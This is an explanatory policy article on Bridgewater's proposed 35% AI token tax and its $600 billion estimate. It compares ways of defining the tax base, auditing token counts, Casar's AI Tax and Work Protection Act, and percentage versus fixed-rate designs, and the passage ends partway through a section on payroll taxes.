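# Bridgewater's proposed AI token tax: its design and the $600 billion revenue estimate

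## What Bridgewater proposed and what it has published

A token tax is a tax on the use of artificial intelligence, charged either on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and writes, or on what customers pay for them. Several American politicians proposed versions of the idea during 2026. That October, the press reported that Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, was also proposing one and had been talking to policymakers in Washington. The firm estimated that a 35% tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030.

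Bridgewater, which Ray Dalio founded in 1975, describes itself as a global macro investment firm. Such firms trade more on broad economic movements, such as shifts in interest rates, currencies and national stock markets, than on the fortunes of single companies. Bridgewater's clients are mostly large institutions. The two executives who speak for its AI proposals are Greg Jensen, the managing chief investment officer, and Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive. Jensen joined in 1996. According to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page, he is also chief investment officer of AIA Labs, an in-house venture that applies AI to markets, and takes part in charitable work on the safe development of AI. Bar Dea has been chief executive since 2022, and the firm credits him on its *Nir Bar Dea* page with leading its transition away from Dalio.

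### Tokens and how companies sell AI use

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Each token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. Developers also convert images and sound into tokens.

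Every token takes some computing time, so the token is a convenient unit for billing. A software company that builds on another firm's model usually pays a price per million tokens, and the rate for tokens the model writes is several times higher than the rate for tokens it reads. Suppose the rates are $10 for writing and $2 for reading. Summarizing a 3,000-token contract in 500 tokens then costs 0.6 cents for the reading and 0.5 cents for the writing, or 1.1 cents in all. Many models also work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers generally charge for that working at the same rate as the answer. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of working first, the same summary costs 5.1 cents.

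Most people who use AI never see a bill of this kind. Individuals and office workers often pay a flat monthly subscription with limits on heavy use. Someone who asks one question a day can pay the same fee as someone who leaves the model writing software for hours, though their token counts may differ a thousandfold. Other companies build AI into a product sold for another purpose, such as an office suite or a customer-service system, and include the cost of the AI in the product's price. Developers also offer free chatbots, which they fund with advertising, paid subscriptions or investors' money.

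A company that runs a model can count the tokens however its customers pay, but each token has a price only if the company bills by the token. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, has posted on his website an op-ed from The American Prospect arguing that AI companies already track usage, because that is how they know what to charge their largest customers. This is a good answer to doubts about whether tokens can be counted, but a 35% tax also needs a dollar amount to apply to. For a subscription, a bundled product or a free chatbot, somebody has to decide what the use was worth.

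### The proposal as the press reported it

The New York Post reported on Bridgewater's proposals on 5 October 2026. Two hedge fund trade publications followed on 6 October, Hedgeweek with *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* and HedgeCo.Net with *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026). They agree on every number, but both drew on the Post, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

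Hedgeweek describes the tax as a 35% levy on AI usage. Bridgewater proposes using the proceeds to buy shares in leading AI companies and distribute them to citizens, rather than to fund a universal basic income. Jensen argues that this would give people a larger economic stake and politicians less control over the benefits.

Bridgewater also thinks the tax system should not favour AI over human workers. An employer owes payroll tax on a worker's wages but none when it pays for an AI model to do the same work. The firm suggests that revenue from the token tax could go towards lower taxes on workers and support for people who lose their jobs to automation. Both trade publications describe these uses as possibilities, more tentatively than the share purchases. Neither reports how Bridgewater would divide the revenue between share purchases and help for workers.

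Alongside the tax, Bridgewater wants closer supervision of companies that control more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity, modeled on the rules for systemically important banks. It also wants the government to regularly interview staff at AI laboratories about safety risks.

The contacts with Washington were informal discussions with policymakers from both parties, which HedgeCo.Net calls lobbying. Neither HedgeCo.Net nor Hedgeweek names a politician who took part. Hedgeweek describes the subject broadly, as disruption to the labour market and the concentration of economic power in a few AI companies, so it is hard to know how much they discussed the tax. The proposal was not a bill in October, and HedgeCo.Net left open whether anyone in Congress would sponsor it. It also mentions critics who doubted that a government could meter AI use for tax purposes, and who asked whether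 compulsory share purchases would be another form of public support for the industry.

Bridgewater joined a debate already under way, which helps explain why it could talk to both sides. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, surveyed that debate in July to argue against AI taxes in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026). He lists President Trump, who wanted AI companies to give "something back to the public", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who was open to taxing them. On the left he names Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the biggest AI companies, and Representative Ro Khanna, who had called for a tax on tokens. In August Casar proposed a token tax bill and Bill Gates also suggested taxing tokens, according to a New York Times newsletter reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

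The closest forerunner is probably the "AI dividend" of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan from April with both main elements of Bridgewater's, a token tax and public stakes in AI companies. Bores would use both, along with changes to the tax code, to fund direct payments to people, but only if AI displaced American workers on a meaningful scale. Bridgewater would use the tax to buy shares and give those shares to citizens.

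### The August paper and the source of the figures

Both trade publications trace the proposals to a "recent paper" by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives, but neither gives its title. "Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime", by Jensen, Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario, is the likely candidate. It appears in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* listing with the date 4 August 2026, two months before the press reports. In its summary, the firm writes of a need for "immediate policy action", and HedgeCo.Net uses the same three words for what the executives demanded. Nothing else that Bridgewater lists from August or September fits. The other items on AI policy are interviews and a newspaper essay, and none has both more than two Bridgewater executives as authors and a call for immediate action.

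The paper came a week after a more cautious message to clients. Reuters reported on 27 July that Jensen and his fellow investment chiefs, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour, saw a crucial role for regulation in preventing harm. They also warned that regulation could destabilise investment in AI by lowering the return on capital or making the long-term outlook less certain. The warning is compatible with proposing a token tax, but it shows the firm had considered that government action might slow the AI industry, whose growth would determine how much the tax raised.

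After the paper came out, Jensen and Bar Dea made their case publicly several times. The descriptions below are based on the summaries on their profile pages and on Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Date (2026) | What appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Paper by Jensen, Bar Dea, DeBois and Rozario | The need for policy action against societal disruption and catastrophic accidents |
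| 14 August | New York Times guest essay by Bar Dea and Jensen | Whether people will share AI's benefits broadly; economic disruption and technological risk |
| 27 August | Interview with Jensen and Bar Dea | Regulation, a major safety incident, preparing for labour displacement |
| 11 September | Interview with Jensen | AI-caused disasters and the regulations needed now |
| 17 September | Jensen's interview with The Information, a technology news site | Concentrated computing power; regulating its largest holders like important banks |
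| 5 and 6 October | Reports by the New York Post, Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net | The token tax, the 35% rate and the $600 billion estimate |
| 14 October | Jensen's quarterly call | AI, national economic rivalry and the concentration of power |
| 26 October | Economist guest essay by Bar Dea and Jensen | Answers to sceptics of AI regulation |

Bridgewater does not mention a tax, a 35% rate or $600 billion in any of these summaries. The closest it comes is its August remarks on sharing AI's benefits and preparing for lost jobs. The description of the October call in Bridgewater's *Managing CIO Greg Jensen Shares Our Global Outlook* also omits the tax, although the call took place a week after the press reports. These omissions are only weak evidence that the papers leave out the proposal, because each summary is just a sentence or two long. Still, the public evidence for both figures is the press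 coverage of 5 and 6 October, in which journalists attribute them to the firm.

The coverage is also unclear about which document or conversation the figures came from. HedgeCo.Net presents the token tax as the paper's most unconventional idea and gives the two numbers in the same sentence. Hedgeweek credits the tax and the estimate to Bridgewater without tying them to a document. The October reports may have combined several sources, since Hedgeweek attributes the 5% threshold for computing power to Jensen personally, and he had made the comparison with banks in his September interview with The Information. The August paper is still the most likely source of the tax estimate, though it could also have come from an interview or the Washington discussions.

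### What Bridgewater and the press leave unspecified

The two trade-press accounts and Bridgewater's public summaries leave out five important assumptions that a revenue estimate depends on, though a full-length paper would have room for them.

- The exact tax base, which is the total activity or spending that the rate applies to. "AI usage" might cover only the tokens that companies sell by the million. It might also take in subscriptions, part of the price of products with AI inside them, and some assumed value for free use. Nor is it clear whether the tax would reach use outside the United States, or models that companies run on their own computers.

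- Whether $600 billion is one year's revenue or a running total. "As much as $600bn by 2030" could describe the year 2030 alone or everything the government had collected by then, and there is no starting date. At a rate of 35% the figure implies about $1.7 trillion of taxable spending, which is a far bolder forecast for a single year than for several years together.

- The growth forecast. Any figure for 2030 needs a view of how fast spending on AI will rise, and Jensen himself had doubts on that subject. In Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), a recording from 28 July, he discusses threats to the revenue growth of the leading AI laboratories from regulation, difficulties with adoption and competition from cheaper models. All three would also reduce what a token tax collects. Whether the estimate allows for them is unknown.

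- The allowance for reduced use. If a 35% tax makes AI dearer, some customers will buy less of it or move to cheaper models. An estimate that ignores such reactions, which economists call a static estimate, will come out too high. The words "as much as" suggest that $600 billion is the top of a range, but neither publication gives the bottom.

- The legal taxpayer. The law could require payment from the developer of the model, from the cloud company that runs it or from the business that uses it. There is one hint. HedgeCo.Net reports Bridgewater's acknowledgement that it would itself be subject to the taxes it recommends. That would be true of a tax on business customers, since Bridgewater uses AI in its investing. It would be equally true of a tax on anyone who operates a model, if AIA Labs runs models of its own.

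## Deciding which AI use to tax

To tax AI usage, lawmakers have to specify which sales count, how to treat usage that involves no sale, and which company files the return. Bridgewater's revenue estimate is based on $1.7 trillion of taxable spending, and each of these choices raises or lowers that amount.

A legislature could tax AI by measuring something other than tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax and a tax on AI companies' revenue as separate options, along with a cloud computing tax, a sales tax on digital goods and a general value-added tax. Tax bases less closely tied to tokens tend to be easier to measure but less specific to AI. For example, in August Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed charging data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she estimates would raise $1.76 billion a year, according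 to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Utilities already meter this electricity, but the tax would apply the same rate to streaming films as to running a chatbot, and the estimated revenue is far below Bridgewater's $600 billion.

### Sales of tokens and subscriptions

The easiest sales to tax are those a model developer makes to other companies by the million tokens, because an auditor can compare the amount on each invoice with the payment in the buyer's accounts. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three Oxford researchers, base their version of the tax on these bills. In *Position*, they define a token tax as a usage-based surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, calculated as a percentage of what the provider charges. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents.

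If the law taxed only charges for tokens, sellers would start charging in other ways. A developer could halve its token price and make up the difference with a monthly platform fee, which would halve its taxable sales without changing what its customers pay. To prevent that, the law has to tax everything a customer pays for access to a model, whatever the invoice calls it.

The tax then also covers subscriptions, and so most of the individuals who pay for AI. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost $60 at the developer's list prices. A 35% tax would be $7 on the fee or $21 on the list value. The fee is probably the better base, because the subscriber paid it, while the other $40 is a discount the developer chose to give. But a tax on a flat fee, like the fee itself, only loosely follows use.

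### AI with no price of its own

Bundled products are harder to tax. An office suite that includes an AI assistant might cost $30 a month. A 35% tax on the full price would be $10.50, most of it on spreadsheets and email. If the company also sells the suite without the assistant for $22, the $8 difference is a fair measure of what the AI is worth, and the tax falls to $2.80. Accountants already divide the price of a bundle in much this way. But the company sets both prices, so it can narrow the gap or stop selling the plain version. The tax authority would then have to count the tokens the assistant processes and value them at the market price of similar tokens.

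A tax set as a percentage of the user's price would collect nothing from a free chatbot or the AI answers at the top of a search page. Exempting free use spares casual users and avoids taxing a service that may earn nothing, but it favours companies funded by advertising over rivals that charge subscribers. A legislature could tax the operator on the market value of the free tokens, or it could tax the advertising. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September with new taxes on both AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*).

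Developers also use their own models heavily, to write software and run research, without billing themselves. Similarly, a search company's advertising division may use a model built by its research division without a sale taking place. If the law exempts internal use, a 35% tax gives companies a strong reason to own a model instead of buying access to one, which only a few can afford to do. Taxing internal use requires an assumed price and a count from the company's own logs, which can't be checked against a customer's records.

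### Open-weight models and use across borders

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. When a hosting company runs such a model and sells access to it, the tax works as it does for any other sale. But a bank that runs the model on its own machines buys chips and electricity, not tokens. Exempting private use would leave hobbyists and universities alone and spare inspectors from checking private servers. It would also let every large buyer legally avoid the tax by running its own models, and the government would lose that revenue. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter critical of the idea, expects large firms to host their own models and negotiate discounts while smaller competitors bear the tax.

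Rep. Greg Casar and his cosponsors chose a middle course. Under their bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This exempts hobbyists, but it makes the tax depend on a motive. A bank that installs a model and handles a fifth more business without hiring anyone has arguably reduced its workforce costs, but it could also truthfully say that it dismissed no one.

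Irwin and colleagues suggest that researchers study two hardware measures: an international registry of advanced chips, and chips with secure components that can confirm how their owners use them. An inspector might learn from a registry that a bank owns 500 advanced chips, but only the secure components, which are more intrusive, would reveal whether those chips ran a language model or a fraud detector.

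Cross-border use also raises the question of which country can tax it. A tax on American model developers would be simple to collect because only a handful of companies would owe it, but a business in Ohio could avoid it by buying tokens from a supplier in France or China. The developers would also owe the tax on sales to customers abroad, who could switch to the same foreign suppliers. Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens where the customer uses them. Under that rule, a French supplier would owe American tax on tokens it sells to the Ohio business, and an American developer would owe no American tax on tokens it sells to a customer in Berlin.

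Taxing AI where it is used protects domestic suppliers and is how value-added taxes generally treat digital services. Foreign sellers must register, or business buyers must report the purchase themselves, and the tax authority needs evidence of where the customer is. A billing address is weak evidence when a multinational buys all its AI through an Irish subsidiary and lets staff in Chicago use it. The rule also removes all AI exports from the American tax base, and Germany or Brazil could then tax them. If Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate is based on American companies' worldwide sales, it includes revenue from taxing exports.

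### Which tokens count

A tax charged as a percentage of the invoice doesn't need to distinguish tokens the model read from tokens it wrote, because the bill already prices both. The distinction matters when the tax authority has to calculate value from a token count. The contract summary in the previous section cost 5.1 cents, of which only 0.5 cents paid for the visible answer. A law that counted only the tokens in visible answers would tax about a tenth of the value and reward developers for moving more of the work out of those answers.

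Also counting the text the model reads and its working solves that problem, but makes the total hard to verify, because the working is usually hidden from the customer and only the developer knows its length. Counts also depend on the language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces. Two developers' tokenizers can divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Irwin and colleagues therefore reject a uniform charge and propose separate rates for different families of models. They worry more about differences between languages than between tokenizers, because they think a tax would push developers towards efficient tokenizers. Without an adjustment, speakers of a language that splits into more pieces would pay more tax for the same question.

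The last question is whether to tax training. Developers pass huge amounts of text through a model while they build it, so a law that taxed all "tokens processed" could cover training by accident. Taxing training would raise money earlier and from fewer companies. But it would also charge them before the model had earned anything, and they could avoid the tax by training abroad and then serving American customers. If training were exempt, the tax authority would have to distinguish it from taxable use. This is difficult because in modern training the model often writes long answers for the developer to score, which is technically the same operation as answering a customer. The practical test is whether anyone outside the development team receives the output, and the tax authority would again depend on internal logs to apply it.

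Some governments measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOPs, and the tax could use that unit for all AI work. Irwin and colleagues accept that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but they object that the count can change when the value of the work does not. If a developer improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations, a tax on operations halves although the customer gets the same code. A tax on tokens has the same problem, because a model that reaches the same answer with 1,000 tokens of working instead of 4,000 would also cut its owner's bill.

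### Tokens that a software firm resells

Much AI reaches its users through an intermediary. For example, a software firm buys tokens from a developer, builds them into a coding assistant and sells the assistant. A tax on every sale would tax those tokens twice.

Suppose the firm buys $100 of tokens and adds $50 for its own work and profit, the tax is 35%, and each seller passes on the whole tax. Without relief, the firm pays $135 for the tokens, so it must charge $185 before tax, and the second round of tax applies to the full $185. A value-added tax avoids this double taxation with a credit. The firm charges its customer tax on the full price, subtracts the tax it paid its supplier, and sends the government the difference.

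| | Tax on every sale | Tax with a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's price for the tokens | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Tax on the developer's sale | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| Firm's price before tax | $185.00 | $150.00 |
| Tax on the firm's sale | $64.75 | $52.50 |
| Credit for tax already paid | none | $35.00 |
| Total the government receives | $99.75 | $52.50 |
| What the customer pays | $249.75 | $202.50 |

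The product is worth $150 before tax in both columns. With the credit, the customer pays 35% tax on top of that. Without it, the effective rate is 66.5%, and a third company in the chain would push it higher. A developer that built its own coding assistant would be taxed only once, so double taxation would also encourage software firms to sell themselves to their suppliers.

The credit also helps enforcement. To claim its $35, the software firm must show an invoice on which the developer charged the tax, which gives the tax authority a second record of the developer's sale. But the United States has no national value-added tax, so it has no federal system for handling such claims. State sales taxes offer a cruder alternative, in which the buyer certifies that it is purchasing for resale and the seller charges no tax.

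Either way, the law has to separate resellers from users. The software firm is clearly reselling tokens. A law firm that drafts a contract with AI and bills the client for the contract is a harder case, because the tokens are an input to something else. Under an ordinary value-added tax, the law firm would get the credit too, and so would every other taxable business. Giving them all the credit would remove the double taxation, but it would also remove all tax on business use, so only households would pay.

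### Whether to tax business use at all

Many economists would welcome that outcome. Their reasoning goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government that can tax final goods freely should generally not tax the inputs to production. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with AI for $100 or with older software and contractors for $120. A 35% tax raises the cost of the AI to $135, so the insurer picks the older method. The government collects nothing, and the country uses $20 more of its resources to process the same claims. A tax on insurance policies could have raised money while leaving the insurer to choose the cheaper method.

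The result depends on conditions that real governments do not meet. In the standard version, the government can set any tax on final goods and tax away companies' pure profits. Economists still treat the result as the starting point, and expect anyone who wants to tax an input to explain why taxing the final product would not be enough.

Two economists have applied the argument to AI in detail. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into stages. In their Stage 1, machines take over more and more work, but people still do the consuming. Taxes on wages then raise less and less. Their model puts a ceiling on what labour taxes can collect as a share of national output:

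(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of output when capital's share of income is 40%, and under 10% when that share is 90%.

Consumption is the natural tax base to replace wages, since people keep spending whether their income comes from wages or shares. A steady tax on all consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It does not penalize saving, so it does not discourage the investment that builds AI. Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax fits this plan when it applies to final consumers. They would exempt business use, following Diamond and Mirrlees.

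Korinek and Lockwood are much more critical of taxes on AI capital, meaning the chips, data centres and robots themselves. *The future of tax policy* (2026), their plainer version for the Brookings Institution, compares a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax unusually high profits, such as those from a monopoly, because a company that earns more than it needs to justify an investment will still make the investment after tax. A general tax on AI capital becomes the main source of revenue only in a hypothetical Stage 2, where AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn without any person consuming it. In their simplest model of that stage, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the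 Brookings analysis.

Their support for a token tax is limited, because their argument for taxing consumption applies to all consumption, and in today's economy they recommend taxing most goods at the same rate. They expect special rates for particular goods to become useful later, as wages matter less. Taxing chatbots at 35% while leaving books and films untaxed therefore needs some further justification. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low and broad taxes, Muresianu draws the usual conclusion from the general argument, which is that the United States should adopt a value-added tax and have no special tax on AI. Muresianu also warns against taxing the tools of production, citing the 1890s, when American tariffs on machinery slowed investment and growth.

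Bridgewater wants the tax system to stop favouring AI over workers. This suggests taxing business purchases of AI, since employers do most of the replacing. Korinek and Lockwood would leave those purchases untaxed, even when an insurer buys a model to replace its claims staff. Irwin, Wu and Barez present the token tax as a way to restore balance between human and automated labour, but they exempt sales from one business to another, including a chatbot that a company buys.

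The best economic case for taxing business use anyway also comes from Korinek. Korinek and Lockwood describe his work with Joseph Stiglitz on taxes that steer invention. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when compensating displaced workers is costly, it can be right to accept some waste in production to discourage technologies that replace labour and encourage ones that make workers more productive. A tax on all tokens is a blunt way to do this, because a nurse who uses a model to write up notes faster pays the same rate as an insurer that uses one to replace its claims staff.

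Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California this year, proposed the opposite of the economists' tax base. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Steyer's campaign said the tax would fall on large-scale corporate use and not on consumers. Casar would not exempt business use either. In interview excerpts published by TaxProf Blog, Casar was asked about the economists' objection and answered that a tax on AI grows as AI-driven unemployment grows, while corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. That is a good reason to link the revenue to the problem, but it does not answer the objection that the tax pushes businesses towards costlier methods.

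The arithmetic suggests that Bridgewater sides with Steyer and Casar on this point. If only the 130 million or so US households paid the tax, $1.7 trillion of taxable spending would come to about $13,000 per household, or more than $3,000 a year if the total covers four years. Households will not spend that much on chatbots by 2030. So the economists who speak most favourably of token taxes are recommending a different, much smaller tax than the one that could raise $600 billion.

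### Checking what companies report

A developer that owes tax on its tokens has a reason to report fewer of them. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways it can do so. A tokenizer can often split the same text in more than one valid way, so the developer can bill the customer for a higher count and report a lower one for tax. It can report a cheap model and run an expensive one, or the reverse. It can also leave out the model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot count if they see only questions and answers.

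Their solution gives the job of checking to the cloud companies that run models on developers' behalf, in three steps.

- The cloud company keeps its own log of token use, and the tax authority compares it with the developer's return. The auditor needs no access to the inside of the model.

- If that fails, the auditor assumes a standard number of tokens for each request to that type of model. The idea comes from Norway, which has used standard values of this kind against tax avoidance. Suppose the standard is 5,000 tokens and a developer reports 2 million requests but only 4 billion tokens. The auditor would assess 10 billion.

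- As a last resort, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model generates its text, so that they can confirm the count directly.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to do the first two steps reliably, so for now a government would need the third. Developers will resist it because it exposes trade secrets. Under the standard count, an honest developer whose customers ask short questions would pay tax on tokens it never processed.

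The comparison works best for a developer that rents computers from another company. Google develops models and runs the cloud they operate on, and other large developers are building their own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a company that does both, but its log would then come from the business that owes the tax, and the comparison would lose most of its value.

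Most of this system is unnecessary when a customer pays a bill. Irwin and colleagues calculate their tax as a percentage of that bill, so the tax authority can audit the payments, as it does for any other company. A developer that splits text into more tokens to charge its customer more also raises its own tax. Token counts become essential when AI has no separate price, and internal use is probably the hardest such case to check.

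To keep the tax manageable, the paper proposes that only companies above a revenue threshold pay it and that a government could wait to introduce it until AI profits had become very large. The threshold spares start-ups but gives a company just below it a reason to stay there or to split in two.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced the most developed American bill on 6 August 2026 with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. It would tax companies that develop large general-purpose models, sell access to them or modify them. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, from a service that summarizes legislation, sets out the calculation. Each company works out two amounts a year and pays the larger:

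- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes;
- 3% of what customers pay it for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies.

Osmonbekov's Fortune article, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), gives the same two starting rates. Casar said in an interview that the double test is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. If a developer starts counting every ten tokens as one, the second amount stays the same because the developer's revenue hasn't changed.

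The test also taxes some use that has no price. A developer with $1 billion of AI revenue owes $30 million on the second measure. If it processes tokens worth $1.8 billion at market prices, including free and internal use, it owes $36 million on the first measure and pays that instead. Because the two rates differ, the token measure applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. This developer could therefore give away or use internally up to $500 million of tokens, on top of $1 billion sold at market prices, without owing more tax.

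The two rates stay at 2% and 3% while U-4, a government measure of unemployment, is at or below 5%, and increase by formula above that. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and those who have given up because they believe there are no jobs for them. This trigger is easy to observe, and it spares the industry the higher rates if the feared job losses never come. But it doesn't distinguish between causes of unemployment, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax on AI companies, while a wave of automation that pushed people into worse-paid jobs might not.

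PRIA excludes some research and nonprofit use, but it lists no general exemption for business customers and no credit for tokens that a software firm resells. The same tokens could therefore be taxed twice, which would be a nuisance at 3% but would reshape the industry at Bridgewater's 35%. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor Departments and could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration that pays for jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

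The higher rate also puts more money at stake in disputes over value. If a company and the Treasury disagree by $1 billion over the value of the company's free and internal tokens, the disputed tax is $20 million at Casar's 2% token rate and $350 million at Bridgewater's 35%. Companies might tolerate a rough valuation method at 2%, but they would probably challenge it in court at 35%.

The bill is still at the first stage. According to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the House sent it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to the Committee on Ways and Means, which handles taxes. Ro Khanna of California, another Democrat, joined as a cosponsor on 20 August, and PRIA lists no recorded vote. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

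### Holtz-Eakin's objection

Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that a tax can be based on tokens. He is president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, and once ran the Congressional Budget Office. In May he told Bloomberg Government that companies can divide and rearrange digital data endlessly, so "it's hard to figure out what one token is". He said a government is in trouble if it cannot identify what it is taxing.

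He is right about the unit. "Discrete units of data" could describe a word, a letter or a single pixel, and developers change their tokenizers when they release new models. With a fixed charge per token, each such change could alter the tax on the same text. Where customers pay for AI, though, a percentage tax needs only the amount they paid. If one developer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,300, but both charge a cent to process it, both owe the same tax. Casar's revenue test relies on this, as does Irwin, Wu and Barez's tax on the provider's bill.

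The objection still applies to free, bundled and internal use, though the difficulty there is mostly in valuing the tokens. A company can use its logs to count the tokens its search engine generated, but not to determine what they would have sold for, since it may never have offered that model to anyone else.

Taxing revenue instead of tokens also means that the law must define an AI service. Search engines, spam filters and translation tools used machine learning long before chatbots existed, and most business software now includes some. Casar narrows the definition by taxing only large general-purpose models. This clearly covers a company that sells access to one, but it is much less clear whether it covers an accounting program that calls on such a model twice a month and otherwise runs ordinary code. At a 35% rate, the program's maker would have good reason to argue that its customers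 are paying for accounting rather than AI.

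## Setting the rate and the form of the tax

Lawmakers can charge a percentage of the price, as Bridgewater proposes, or a fixed amount per million tokens. Revenue from a percentage tax depends on how much customers spend, while revenue from a fixed amount depends on the number of tokens processed. The choice matters a great deal for AI because prices differ widely between models and tend to fall as use grows.

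### A percentage of the price or a fixed sum per token

In late 2025 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens generated by Claude Opus 4.5, then its top model. OpenAI charged 40 cents for as many from GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model in its GPT-5 family. Both companies have since released newer models, but the two prices show how differently the taxes work. A convenient figure for the fixed sum is 50 cents per million tokens. *Taxing the Machine*, by the blogger ranbeer, credits the investor Mark Cuban with the idea of charging commercial AI providers a little less than that.

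| Per million tokens written | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | $25.00 | $0.40 |
| 35% tax | $8.75 | $0.14 |
| Fixed tax of 50 cents | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Fixed tax as a share of the price | 2% | 125% |

The contrast is even greater for tokens the models read. These cost $5 per million on the expensive model and 5 cents on the cheap one, so the fixed tax raises the price by 10% and 1,000%, respectively. A customer who sorts millions of short emails with a small model would pay far more tax, relative to the bill, than one who drafts a merger agreement with a top model. Some customers would switch to more expensive models, which usually need more computing power for each token.

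The two taxes also diverge over time. Suppose customers buy 1,000 trillion tokens a year at an average of $2 per million, so that they spend $2 billion. A 35% tax and a fixed tax of 70 cents per million tokens both raise $700 million. Then prices halve and use doubles, twice in a row:

| | Spending | Revenue at 35% | Revenue at 70 cents per million | 70 cents as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
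| Start | $2 billion | $700 million | $700 million | 35% |
| Prices halve, use doubles | $2 billion | $700 million | $1.4 billion | 70% |
| The same again | $2 billion | $700 million | $2.8 billion | 140% |

The percentage tax raises the same amount throughout because spending hasn't changed. Revenue from the fixed tax doubles each time, but so does the tax as a share of the price, and customers would be unlikely to keep doubling their use once the tax exceeded the price. If use grew by only 50% when prices halved, the percentage tax would raise $525 million after the first round and the fixed tax $1.05 billion.

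Congress would therefore have to keep cutting a fixed rate to stop the tax from becoming prohibitive, but Congress has a poor record of updating fixed taxes. The federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has since cut its real value by more than half. A fixed token tax would instead grow heavier every year if Congress left it unchanged.

A fixed tax would also raise only modest sums at today's scale. ranbeer estimates that developers bought roughly 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025 (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion). At that volume, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise about $9 billion a year. Raising $600 billion in a single year at the same rate would require about 67 times as many tokens.

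A percentage tax has another advantage when sellers have market power, as the largest AI developers probably do. If a developer gets its customers to pay $1 more, it keeps the whole dollar under a fixed tax but only 74 cents under a 35% tax added to the price, so it gains less from a high markup under the percentage tax. Economists generally find that a percentage tax on a monopolist can therefore raise the same revenue with a lower final price.

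The fixed sum is still useful where the price is zero or artificial. A legislature could charge 35% of the price, with a minimum of, say, 5 cents per million tokens. The tax on a million tokens written by GPT-5 nano would already be 14 cents, so the minimum would affect only free use, internal use and very cheap sales. In his op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar suggested measuring computing power as well as tokens so that companies could not manipulate the count. He also wanted a higher rate for big corporations than for individuals. That would spare households the higher rate, but it would give a large company a reason to buy its AI through a smaller one.

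### Taxing AI work like human work

The form of the tax is not a reason to set the rate at 35% rather than 5% or 100%. One possible reason is Bridgewater's principle that AI should have no tax advantage over human labour. Separating the taxes on wages from the way companies deduct their costs helps to test whether this principle supports a 35% rate.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes taxing companies' AI use, partly to replace the payroll tax the government loses when employers switch from staff to AI. The main federal payroll tax is 15.3% of wages, with 12.4% going to Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and 2.9% to Medicare, which pays for older people's health care. The employer and the worker each owe half. In 2026 the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of annual pay, and high earners owe an extra 0.9% for Medicare.

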